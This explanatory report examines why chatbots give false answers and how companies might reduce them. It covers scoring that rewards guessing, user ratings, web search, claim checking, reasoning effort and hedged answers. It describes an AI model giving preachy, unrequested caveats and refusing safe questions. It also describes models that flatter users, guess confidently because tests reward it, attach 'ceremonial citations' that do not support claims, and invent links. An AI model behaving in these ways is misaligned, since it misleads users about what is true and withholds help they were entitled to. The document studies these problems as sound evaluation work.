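In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI announced changes to its release process. Until then, it had used tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It now committed to treating hallucination, deception and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to stop a release, even when A/B results looked good and the evidence was only qualitative. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early, but it did not promise to stop using thumbs-up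 and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed. It also did not report whether the updated model made more factual errors. The episode is good evidence that users can approve of a model that has become worse, but only indirect evidence that their approval increases hallucinations.

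### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Tests can reward guessing even when the grader knows every answer. Kalai and colleagues compare most AI tests to a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

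The two OpenAI models compared earlier on hard factual questions show the effect. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini would rank higher despite making almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising confident errors more than uncertainty, as some school exams have long done. The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the lowest confidence at which the developer wants an answer. The average score for answering is then

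*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The average score for answering is zero, the same as for abstaining, when *p* equals *t*, and positive only when *p* is higher. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 90% sure gains 0.6 points on average by answering (0.9 − 0.1 × 3). A model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), so it should abstain.

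The next table applies different penalties to the results for OpenAI's two models, with scores per 100 questions.

| Cost of an error | Confidence needed | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |

Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each error would put the newer model ahead. But if a full point were deducted, a program that never answered would score 0 and beat both models. The penalty therefore has to reflect how much harm an error does compared with a missing answer.

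Tests don't cause hallucinations directly, as OpenAI acknowledges, because a model doesn't learn from a test unless developers train it on the test. The argument depends on developers choosing training methods and model versions that do well on leaderboards. If they do, a few extra tests for hallucination will have little influence beside hundreds that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main tests are scored. The effect would depend on how closely companies follow the leaderboards, which outsiders can't easily measure.

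User approval can reward guessing even more strongly than these tests do, because a wrong answer that nobody notices scores as well as a right one. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for each answer a user accepts, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for each error a user notices. If users notice 5% of errors, as with the hidden errors in the earlier invented example, a wrong answer scores 0.8 points on average (0.95 − 0.05 × 3), so the model does better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong than by saying "I don't know".

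To make a model abstain below 75% confidence under these conditions, the developer would have to deduct 79 points for each error users notice, because the other 95% of errors each earn a point (0.95 − 0.05 × 79 = −3). With a penalty that large, if users mistakenly reject only 1% of correct answers, the average reward for a correct answer falls from 1 point to 0.2. A better solution is to check the facts separately, for instance with an AI grader that searches the web, and to give that check enough weight to override users' approval of an error.

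### Complaints about caveats and refusals

A model that abstains more often will also draw complaints. In Anthropic's interviews, 11.7% of people worried that AI was too restricted. In March 2026, OpenAI said users had complained that GPT-5.2 Instant refused questions it could safely answer and sometimes sounded "overly cautious or preachy". Its successor, GPT-5.3 Instant, refused less often and added fewer caveats.

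OpenAI's example was a request for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant began by explaining that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target at long range, then provided some formulas and finally asked whether the question was about a game, a story, physics or real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed to help straight away and asked for details such as the arrow's mass and speed. The preamble had contained no information about whether the calculations were right, so removing it didn't make the answer less honest.

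The newer answer did keep one important caveat. It calculated that an arrow shot at about 91 metres a second would travel 845 metres without air resistance, then added that real arrows typically reach only 200 to 350 metres. Without the second figure, a user would expect the arrow to fly more than twice as far as it typically would.

The number of caveats is a poor measure of how well a model expresses uncertainty. In the same announcement, the older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was too cautious about archery but answered a baseball question wrongly without hedging. When asked about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 offseason, it named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which was from the previous offseason.

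GPT-5.3 Instant also made fewer factual errors than earlier models in OpenAI's tests, so a company can cut caveats and improve accuracy at the same time. But user ratings are a risky way to choose which caveats to cut. A user who gives a hedged answer a thumbs-down might be annoyed by a lecture or by an honest admission of doubt, and the rating alone doesn't show which. Training a model on such ratings could remove both.

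Refusals may also cause fewer complaints than people assume. In public logs of older chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of responses were refusals, and that refusals were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. Most people who complained in those chats were unhappy with an answer they had received.

### Whether frequent abstention would drive people away

Companies also have a commercial argument against abstention, because a chatbot that often says "I don't know" could lose customers to one that guesses. Users see every abstention but miss many of the errors. If they noticed 5% of errors, then in 100 of the hard questions above they would catch about four of o4-mini's 75 wrong answers and see one abstention, or about five failures in total. With GPT-5-thinking-mini they would see about 53 failures, nearly all of them abstentions, even though it would give only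 about a third as many wrong answers. Some of the chatbot users whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed already switched to another chatbot when a conversation went wrong.

One reply is that users lose little from the extra abstentions. Compared with o4-mini, the newer model abstained on 51 more questions in every 100, giving 49 fewer wrong answers and two fewer right ones. The test also consists of hard factual questions, so people would see far fewer abstentions in ordinary use, where they often want help with a draft or an explanation of something well known.

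Some non-users in Pew's survey distrusted chatbots' accuracy, which suggests that false answers can also lose a company customers. Pew did not ask whether these people would try a chatbot that admitted what it didn't know. Some might, but others might see its abstentions as further proof that it was useless.

A company can also set different confidence thresholds for different subjects. It might require 50% confidence for the release year of a film, where a wrong answer does little harm, but 95% for a dose of medicine. By the formula above, a wrong answer would lose 1 point for the film and 19 for the dose. A model can often give part of an answer. For a question about Illingworth's paper, it could describe the topic and include a note that it lacks information about the findings.

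These replies make abstaining less of a disadvantage, but a rival that guesses still benefits while its errors go unnoticed. That benefit shrinks as users catch more errors. If they caught every one, o4-mini would have 76 visible failures in 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would have 78, counting both wrong answers and abstentions. Customers would then have to decide whether they prefer a wrong answer or none. The commercial argument for guessing is therefore weakest in fields such as law, where somebody will usually check a citation, and strongest where nobody checks.

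### How often current models guess

Results from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis show that companies have made very different choices about guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's test of factual knowledge, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and models must answer without tools such as web search. In October 2026, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so older scores are not comparable with newer ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

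Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Because this formula leaves out correct answers, it measures how often a model gave a wrong answer among the questions it failed to answer correctly, not the share of all its responses that were wrong. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets five wrong and abstains on five. Its hallucination rate is 50%, although only 5% of its responses were wrong. Another model answers 20 correctly, gets 16 wrong and abstains on 64. Its rate is only 20%, although it made more than three times as many errors.

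Rates differ widely between companies. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which was then available only to selected users. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were both at 50%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

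The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Readers can use it to work out how often four of the models were wrong across all questions. The figures in the table are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
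| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 was wrong less often than Claude Opus 5.5 but had a higher hallucination rate, because it answered more questions correctly and abstained on fewer of the rest. The hallucination rate also rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model may guess more, or it may have learned the answers to questions on which the older one abstained.

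The best of the four models depends on the penalty for an error. Fable is well ahead when there is no penalty, and it still leads when the penalty is 1 point. At 3 points, Fable and the two Gemini models are almost level, scoring between 42 and 44. At 9 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 90% confidence, Argon scores about 29 and Fable about −29. Somebody who might act on a wrong answer without checking it would therefore do better with Argon, provided they could accept no full answer to half of their hard questions. Fable would be the better choice for preparing for a pub quiz.

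A low hallucination rate doesn't require a large model. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates in the test, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues argue that it can be easier for a small model to detect its limits. A model with no ability in Māori can decline any question in the language, while one with some ability has to estimate its confidence in each answer. A low rate also doesn't prove that a model is useful, since a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0%.

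Artificial Analysis has partly adopted the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues want. Its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to a low hallucination rate. For a model that answers half of the questions correctly and abstains on the rest, one more correct answer raises the index by as much as one wrong answer lowers it, so a guess improves the model's expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. HLE-Diamond, another test of knowledge and reasoning, makes up another 10% of the index and still counts only right answers.

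These results are for models without web access, most of them run at high or maximum effort. In a consumer app, the same model may search before answering or run at lower effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so the effort setting can change how readily a model guesses.

### Whether corrections typed into the chat can train a model

A typed correction contains more information than a thumbs-down because it often explains what was wrong. Developers could train a model to avoid answers that drew complaints and imitate those that drew praise. But Liu and colleagues found that in two public collections of conversations, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read examples, they found that users tended to praise a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. In one collection, many users were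 trying to get around the chatbot's rules and used praise to encourage it.

They then tested several ways of learning from feedback. The simplest pushed a model towards praised answers and away from criticised ones. In the others, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote new answers for a weaker model to imitate. GPT-4o-mini answered either random requests or requests that had led to complaints, and in one version it also read the complaint. The table shows results for one small model, Vicuna-7B, trained on one of the collections. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers, and higher scores are better.

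| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Praise and criticism | 6.09 | 21.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.37 | 28.9 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.53 | 28.7 |
| New answers that also used the complaint | 6.68 | 24.5 |

Training on praise and criticism alone did not help this model on MT-Bench and made it worse on WildBench. Using the content of the complaints gave the best result on MT-Bench's short questions, but a worse result than no further training on WildBench's hard ones. Across two small models and both collections, training on answers written with the complaint always led to lower WildBench scores than training on answers written without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes may follow those requests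 less closely.

The grading could also be at fault. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare the two kinds of new answer directly. Given only the original request, it preferred the answer written with the complaint 19% of the time. This rose to 48% when the complaint was included. Much of the result depended on whether the reward model had information about what the user wanted.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues focus on this in their reply. In their test with planted errors, the larger model fixed 96% of the errors when it had a user's feedback and 86% when it didn't. But an AI judge preferred the answers written without feedback in 38% of comparisons and those written with it in 27%, and called the rest a tie. In many of these comparisons both answers had fixed the error, so the judge could reasonably choose on other grounds. But as described earlier, it often chose the wrong answer even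 when only one was right. If GPT-4 made similar mistakes, Liu and colleagues' scores would understate the value of complaints.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repaired individual answers but did not train a model on the repairs, so the reply doesn't settle whether complaints make good training data. Neither study measured whether training on complaints reduces factual errors, because MT-Bench and WildBench grade overall answer quality. A team could test this by checking the disputed facts in a set of complaints, training one model on the confirmed errors and another on the same number of random conversations, and comparing how many false claims each makes on new questions.

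## Reducing false answers with search, checking and extra reasoning

A company can also leave the model as it is and change how the product writes each answer. The product can search the web first, check a draft before the user sees it, or have the model reason for longer. These steps cost the company money each time they run, so it has to decide which questions justify them.

### How a web search goes wrong

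In late May 2025, journalists at European public broadcasters asked chatbots "Who is the Pope?" Pope Francis had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot each named Francis in at least one answer. The answers appear in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

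Retrieval is meant to prevent false answers, but each of its steps can fail. The model first decides whether to search. If it does, it writes a query such as "current pope", and a search engine returns a list of pages. Software adds text from a few of those pages to the model's input. The model then drafts an answer from that text and attaches links to its claims.

A model that doesn't search can only use what it learned in training. Gemini named Francis as pope without giving a link, and suggested that the user look for articles about him on the website of NOS, a Dutch broadcaster. It probably didn't search, though the journalists couldn't confirm this because they saw only the answer. Deciding when to search is hard because nothing in a model's older training text marks a fact as out of date. Searching every time would solve this, but it would also delay answers to questions that don't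 need a search, such as what the capital of France is.

A poor search query can miss pages that exist. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity replied that RTP had no information on the subject, although RTP had published articles about it. Another possible explanation is that Perplexity's software may not have had access to the site. When a Georgian broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

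The search may also return unsuitable pages. Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006. ChatGPT and Copilot both used a website that Czech military intelligence had identified as a source of Russian disinformation. In a small test of 100 news queries to four AI tools, IPPR's *Revealed* found that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC.

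A model can still write the wrong answer when it has the right page. Copilot's reply to NOS named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death, citing the same Wikipedia page for both. A better search would not have fixed the error, because the reply already contained the information needed to correct it.

A chatbot can link to the wrong source even when its claim is correct. ChatGPT correctly wrote that Francis became pope in March 2013 and was the first from Latin America, but its link led to the Wikipedia page about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster that had asked the question. Gemini attributed a remark about Musk to a Radio France comedy segment but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. Yle's reviewers called such links "ceremonial citations", because they make an answer look well researched without supporting it.

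This fault is fairly common in search summaries too. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. A small fraction of those cases were fabrications, and the rest lacked citations. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the study does not show that one claim in nine was false. But a user who opened the link could not tell whether the claim was true. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only about one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

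Searching the web adds cost and delay to an answer. In 2025, Anthropic charged developers $10 per 1,000 web searches, or one cent each, plus the cost of processing the results. At ten million searches a day, the searches alone would cost $100,000 a day. The user also has to wait while the software searches and opens pages.

### Tests of chatbots on the news

The BBC ran its first test in December 2024 and published the results the following February. Research Live's *BBC research finds 'significant issues' over accuracy of AI responses* reports that the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them about the news, and that BBC journalists reviewed the answers. About a fifth of the answers introduced factual mistakes, and the chatbots altered or invented about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles.

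*7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than half of the answers contained "significant errors". But the BBC's 51% covers significant issues of any type, including missing context and poor sourcing, so it is not a hallucination rate.

In the larger test, in May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questto the free versions of the same four assistants, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and opinions added by the assistant. They found that 45% of answers had a significant issue, which the EBU defines as something that could materially mislead the user. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%.

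| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini was about as accurate as the others in the table. All four had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers. Gemini looks far worse in the table because of how it cited sources. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, and in 54% it made incorrect or unverifiable claims about where its information came from, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links that did not include CBC.

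The test's design probably made this worse. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded by crediting the broadcaster without using its sources. Few users give such an instruction, so Gemini may attribute claims to the wrong outlet less often in everyday use.

In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. That fall is too large to be luck, given that the rounds covered 362 and 237 answers respectively. Accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance. The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, so the comparison may understate how much the products improved.

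Search seems to have made chatbots decline fewer questions. The assistants refused 0.5% of questions in the 2025 study, down from 3% in the first BBC round. The EBU also quotes NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, which found that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% to zero in the year to August 2025, as they adopted web search. NewsGuard saw this as one reason they repeated more false claims. A company that adds retrieval therefore has to check whether its chatbot now answers questions it should decline.

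Answers about changing events were the most likely to have problems. Excluding sourcing issues, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research regularly, but the closest tests from 2026 come from other organisations. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. They asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. About three-quarters of the answers debunked the story. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise.

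NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, counting a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. Chatbots left the false stories unchallenged less often than search results did, while the AI summaries above the results did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's did not. Products that search the same web may therefore give quite different answers, depending on how they use the pages.

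Other tests found higher error rates because they measured different things. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found in January that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. NPR judged only the main claim, so an answer that debunked a story but got a date wrong could still count as correct.

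### How far fact checks correct chatbots

Retrieval can correct an answer without any change to the model, as long as someone publishes the correction. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested this in a trial it reported in August 2026. Starting in February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models the question just before publishing their article and again afterwards.

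In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before its articles appeared and six after. Many of the errors concerned images. Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all misidentified an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair window as real, then gave correct answers after the fact check came out.

Some entries in Full Fact's list cover several models. Counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication and seven afterwards. Six of the seven repeated an earlier error. In the other, Grok made a new error. It dropped a quotation it had falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but wrote that he was not the mayor.

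The models therefore corrected at most 54 of the 60 wrong answers. The true number could be lower, because Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked again. It also doesn't give the total number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors.

Other websites may also have debunked the same claims between the two attempts. The best evidence that Full Fact's articles led to the corrections is that some corrected answers cited them, including Grok's answer about a fake picture of burning ambulances. But two Gemini models still identified a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real after Full Fact's article was online, so publishing a correction doesn't ensure that a model will find or use it.

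Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. The objection about outdated models is fair for two of the three that Full Fact used. The retest is weaker evidence because Google ran it after Full Fact got in touch, when the fact checks were presumably already online. OpenAI also objected to the use of the developer channel, and pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves.

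Even when this kind of correction works, it helps only people who ask later. It also depends on a claim being prominent enough for a fact-checker to investigate. Nobody is likely to publish a fact check of a false summary that one researcher received of his own poetry study.

If a team repeats a user's question once and gets the right answer, that doesn't prove the fault has gone, because the model may answer differently on another day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and reviewed the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were reliable, but models sometimes presented outdated information as current, and a few changed their answers from one day to the next.

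### Checking a draft claim by claim

A product can also check an answer after the model has drafted it. Software splits the draft into separate claims, the model or a search tool checks each one, and the model rewrites the answer without the claims that failed. For example, the false summary of Illingworth's poetry study said that poetry boosts memory by 27%. A checker that opened the paper would find that the study didn't measure memory, and the model would delete the claim.

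*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, by Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues at Meta (2023), describes an influential early method for having a model check its own answers. The model drafted an answer, wrote questions to test the facts in it, answered those questions separately and then revised the draft. The method worked best when the prompts for those questions left out the draft, since a model tends to repeat its own errors when they are in the prompt.

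Researchers tested the method on short biographies written by a Llama model. The share of facts that Wikipedia supported rose from 56% to 71%, while the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. On average, each biography lost about half a supported fact and nearly four unsupported ones. The model had no web access, so the gain came entirely from better use of what it had already learned, and the method can't help with facts it never learned.

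For such facts, the checker needs outside evidence, and its accuracy depends heavily on what that evidence is. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. The standard models did poorly. Extra reasoning barely helped, and web search helped moderately. When the researchers supplied PolitiFact's own summaries, the models' average score more than tripled.

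Search helped little even though, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, nearly 99% of the sources the models cited were generally credible, and they cited PolitiFact most often. The models may have failed to find the right article for a particular claim, or found it and misjudged the verdict. The summaries avoided both problems because they practically contained the answer. The result is more encouraging for products that can check claims against a trusted collection, such as official medicine leaflets, than for those that have to check any claim against the open web.

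A checker that examines only the claims in a draft will miss anything the draft leaves out. Full Fact found that several models gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer could mislead a reader in Scotland even if every sentence matched an official page.

The cost of checking an answer rises with the number of claims in it. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a checker that split an answer into individual facts and ran up to five searches for each. It cost about 19 cents per answer, compared with $4 for human checkers. That is cheap for a test of a few thousand answers, but checking ten million answers a day would cost $1.9 million daily. Newer models may do the job for less, but a company still has good reason to reserve full checks for answers where an error could do harm.

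Users can do a crude check themselves. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert whom NPR interviewed, asks the chatbot to look at the evidence again and summarise it, and finds the second answer is usually better. This is one expert's experience, but trying it takes only a few seconds.

### When extra reasoning helps and when it hurts

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. This helps most when the model can work out the answer, such as by counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, and should help much less with a stranger's birthday.

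The first prominent warning came in April 2025 with two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Their system card gives results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The last column of the table shows what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o1 (older) | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

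OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct claims as well as more false ones. The table only partly supports that explanation. If the percentages are shares of all questions, o3 did attempt more questions than o1, but it also got more than a third of its attempts wrong, compared with about a quarter for o1. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor result partly to its size, since smaller models have less knowledge of the world.

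These results can't prove that reasoning causes hallucinations, though people often cite them as proof. The older o1 was also a reasoning model, and the three models differed in size and training. A fair test would run one model at several levels of reasoning effort.

Later results are more favourable. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tested the model with web search on prompts that represented real ChatGPT use. With reasoning, 4.8% of GPT-5's answers contained a factual error, compared with 11.6% without reasoning and 22% for o3. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning either, because the fast and reasoning versions of GPT-5 were separate models. But it shows that a reasoning model can be much more accurate than o3 when it can search the web.

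Gemini 4 Carbon's results at medium and high effort suggest that more reasoning can still lead to more guessing when a model has no web access. DeVerna and colleagues also found that reasoning added little to fact-checking. Together, these findings suggest that a team should give the model evidence before increasing its reasoning effort.

Since August 2026, ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to set reasoning effort with a slider. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the company runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because these represent "the vast majority of usage". A high score at maximum effort is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the answers most people get.

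Extra searching, checking or reasoning makes an answer slower as well as more expensive. Suppose a model writes a 200-word answer at 50 words a second, so the user waits four seconds. If the model first writes 2,000 words of reasoning, the user waits 44 seconds and the company pays for eleven times as much text. Users might accept that wait for a tax question but leave if every recipe took as long.

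### Stricter handling of medical, legal and financial questions

A product can sort questions by how much harm an error could do and adjust its settings to match. For a question about health, law or money, it might require a search of official sources, reason for longer, check each claim and decline to answer more readily.

Which?, the British consumer organisation, has published examples of errors that such a system would need to catch. Copilot wrongly stated that passengers are always entitled to a full refund if a flight is cancelled or delayed. Asked by Which? "Do I need travel insurance?", ChatGPT answered that insurance was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area. Only travellers who need a visa must have insurance, and UK residents generally don't need a visa. More reasoning might not have helped, because the rule depends on who is travelling. The product should have asked about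 the traveller's nationality or given the rule for each case.

OpenAI's newer models do better on such questions. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.0 out of 100 in August, compared with 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. The gain is large, but there is still plenty of reason for extra checks.

The sorting can fail. "How many of these can I take?" contains no medical word, and the product may recognise it as a medical question only from the photograph of a pill bottle above it. A more cautious system will catch more of these questions, but it will also delay the answer for someone asking the same thing about free samples in a shop.

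### Choosing a fix for invented citations

A complaint about "fake citations" could mean that the paper doesn't exist, or that it exists but doesn't support the claim. A fix for one fault may do nothing for the other, so a team that received many such complaints would first read a sample of the reported conversations.

| Measure | Paper doesn't exist | Real paper, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
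| More reasoning, no search | Little help | Little help |
| Web search | Helps, but some invented links remain | Helps only if the model reads the page correctly |
| Looking up each reference in a catalogue | Catches most | No help |
| Opening each source and checking the claim | Catches most | Catches many |

Web search alone is not enough to fix either fault. In the EBU's study, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced plausible links to pages that did not exist. The team can use a simple rule in ordinary software to delete any link that the search did not return. For academic papers, it can look up the title, authors and year in a registry of scholarly publications such as Crossref.

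If most of the complaints concern papers that don't exist, the catalogue lookup is the best first choice because it is fast, costs little and doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. When a reference has no match, the product should search again, then replace the reference or tell the user it found no source. It should not call the reference fake, since catalogues omit some old books and recent preprints. The team could then add the more expensive check of opening the source for medical and legal answers.

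Before releasing the fix, the team would run the old and new versions on past complaints and on a random set of requests for references. It would then test the new version on live traffic by randomly assigning half of the users to it. Assigning users rather than individual messages keeps each person on the same version throughout a conversation.

The team should select answers for review by what the user asked for. If it reviewed only answers that contained references, the two groups would no longer be comparable, because the fix changes which answers contain them. Reviewers would check the references without knowing which version had produced them, and count how many were invented, how many were real but didn't support the claim, and how many were correct. They need to count the correct ones because a chatbot that never cited anything would have no invented references.

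Suppose 4% of the old version's answers to such requests contain an invented reference, and the team hopes to halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance, it would need to review about 1,140 answers from each group, one per user. If the team counted complaints instead, it would need nearly 600,000 answers per group, assuming that users notice 5% of these errors and report 4% of those they notice, as in the earlier invented example.

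Offline and live results may disagree. In OpenAI's August tests, GPT-5.6 Sol handled simulated conversations about self-harm significantly worse than its predecessor, but experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the difference. The simulations were deliberately difficult, so they could reveal a weakness that is rare in real use and that a live experiment could be too small to detect. A team whose citation fix brought an improvement only on old complaints should suspect that ordinary requests are different and review more of them before releasing the fix to everyone.

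The team would also compare waiting times, costs and how often users had to repeat their request. Above all, it should check whether more real papers are being cited for claims they don't support. A model that has to replace a rejected reference may substitute any real paper on roughly the right subject. That paper would pass the catalogue check, and a user would have to read it to discover the error.

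## Warning users and showing uncertainty

A company can also change how it presents answers to help users accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called underreliance. A measure that only makes users more suspicious reduces overreliance but increases underreliance.

Suppose a user reads 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the company then adds a stern warning to every answer. The table uses invented numbers to show how she responds before and after the change.

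| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| 80 right answers | 76 before, 60 after | 4 before, 20 after |
| 20 wrong answers | 16 before, 12 after | 4 before, 8 after |

With the warning, she rejects four more wrong answers but also 16 more right ones, so her correct decisions fall from 80 to 68. That might be worthwhile for medicine doses, where a wrong answer can do serious harm and rejecting a right one may only mean spending a few minutes checking the leaflet. For film release years it would be a nuisance. A better display would widen the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers she accepts. This warning lowers both shares by 20 percentage points, so the gap stays at 15.

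### Standing notices and hedged answers

The most common warning is a note near the chat box that the chatbot can make mistakes. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* describes such warnings as ubiquitous on the major platforms. The same note appears whether an answer is right or wrong, so it can't help users tell which it is.

A hedge inside the answer, such as "I'm not sure, but", can vary from one answer to the next. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment in which 404 American online workers answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from an AI search tool, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Some of them saw answers without hedges. For the rest, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person or in an impersonal form such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like". All participants could search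 the web.

| Group | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain answers | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

People who saw answers without hedges went along with the AI on about two-thirds of the questions it got wrong. First-person hedges cut that to about half, and the group as a whole showed no sign of rejecting more of the AI's correct answers. The overall improvement from impersonal hedges was small enough to be due to chance.

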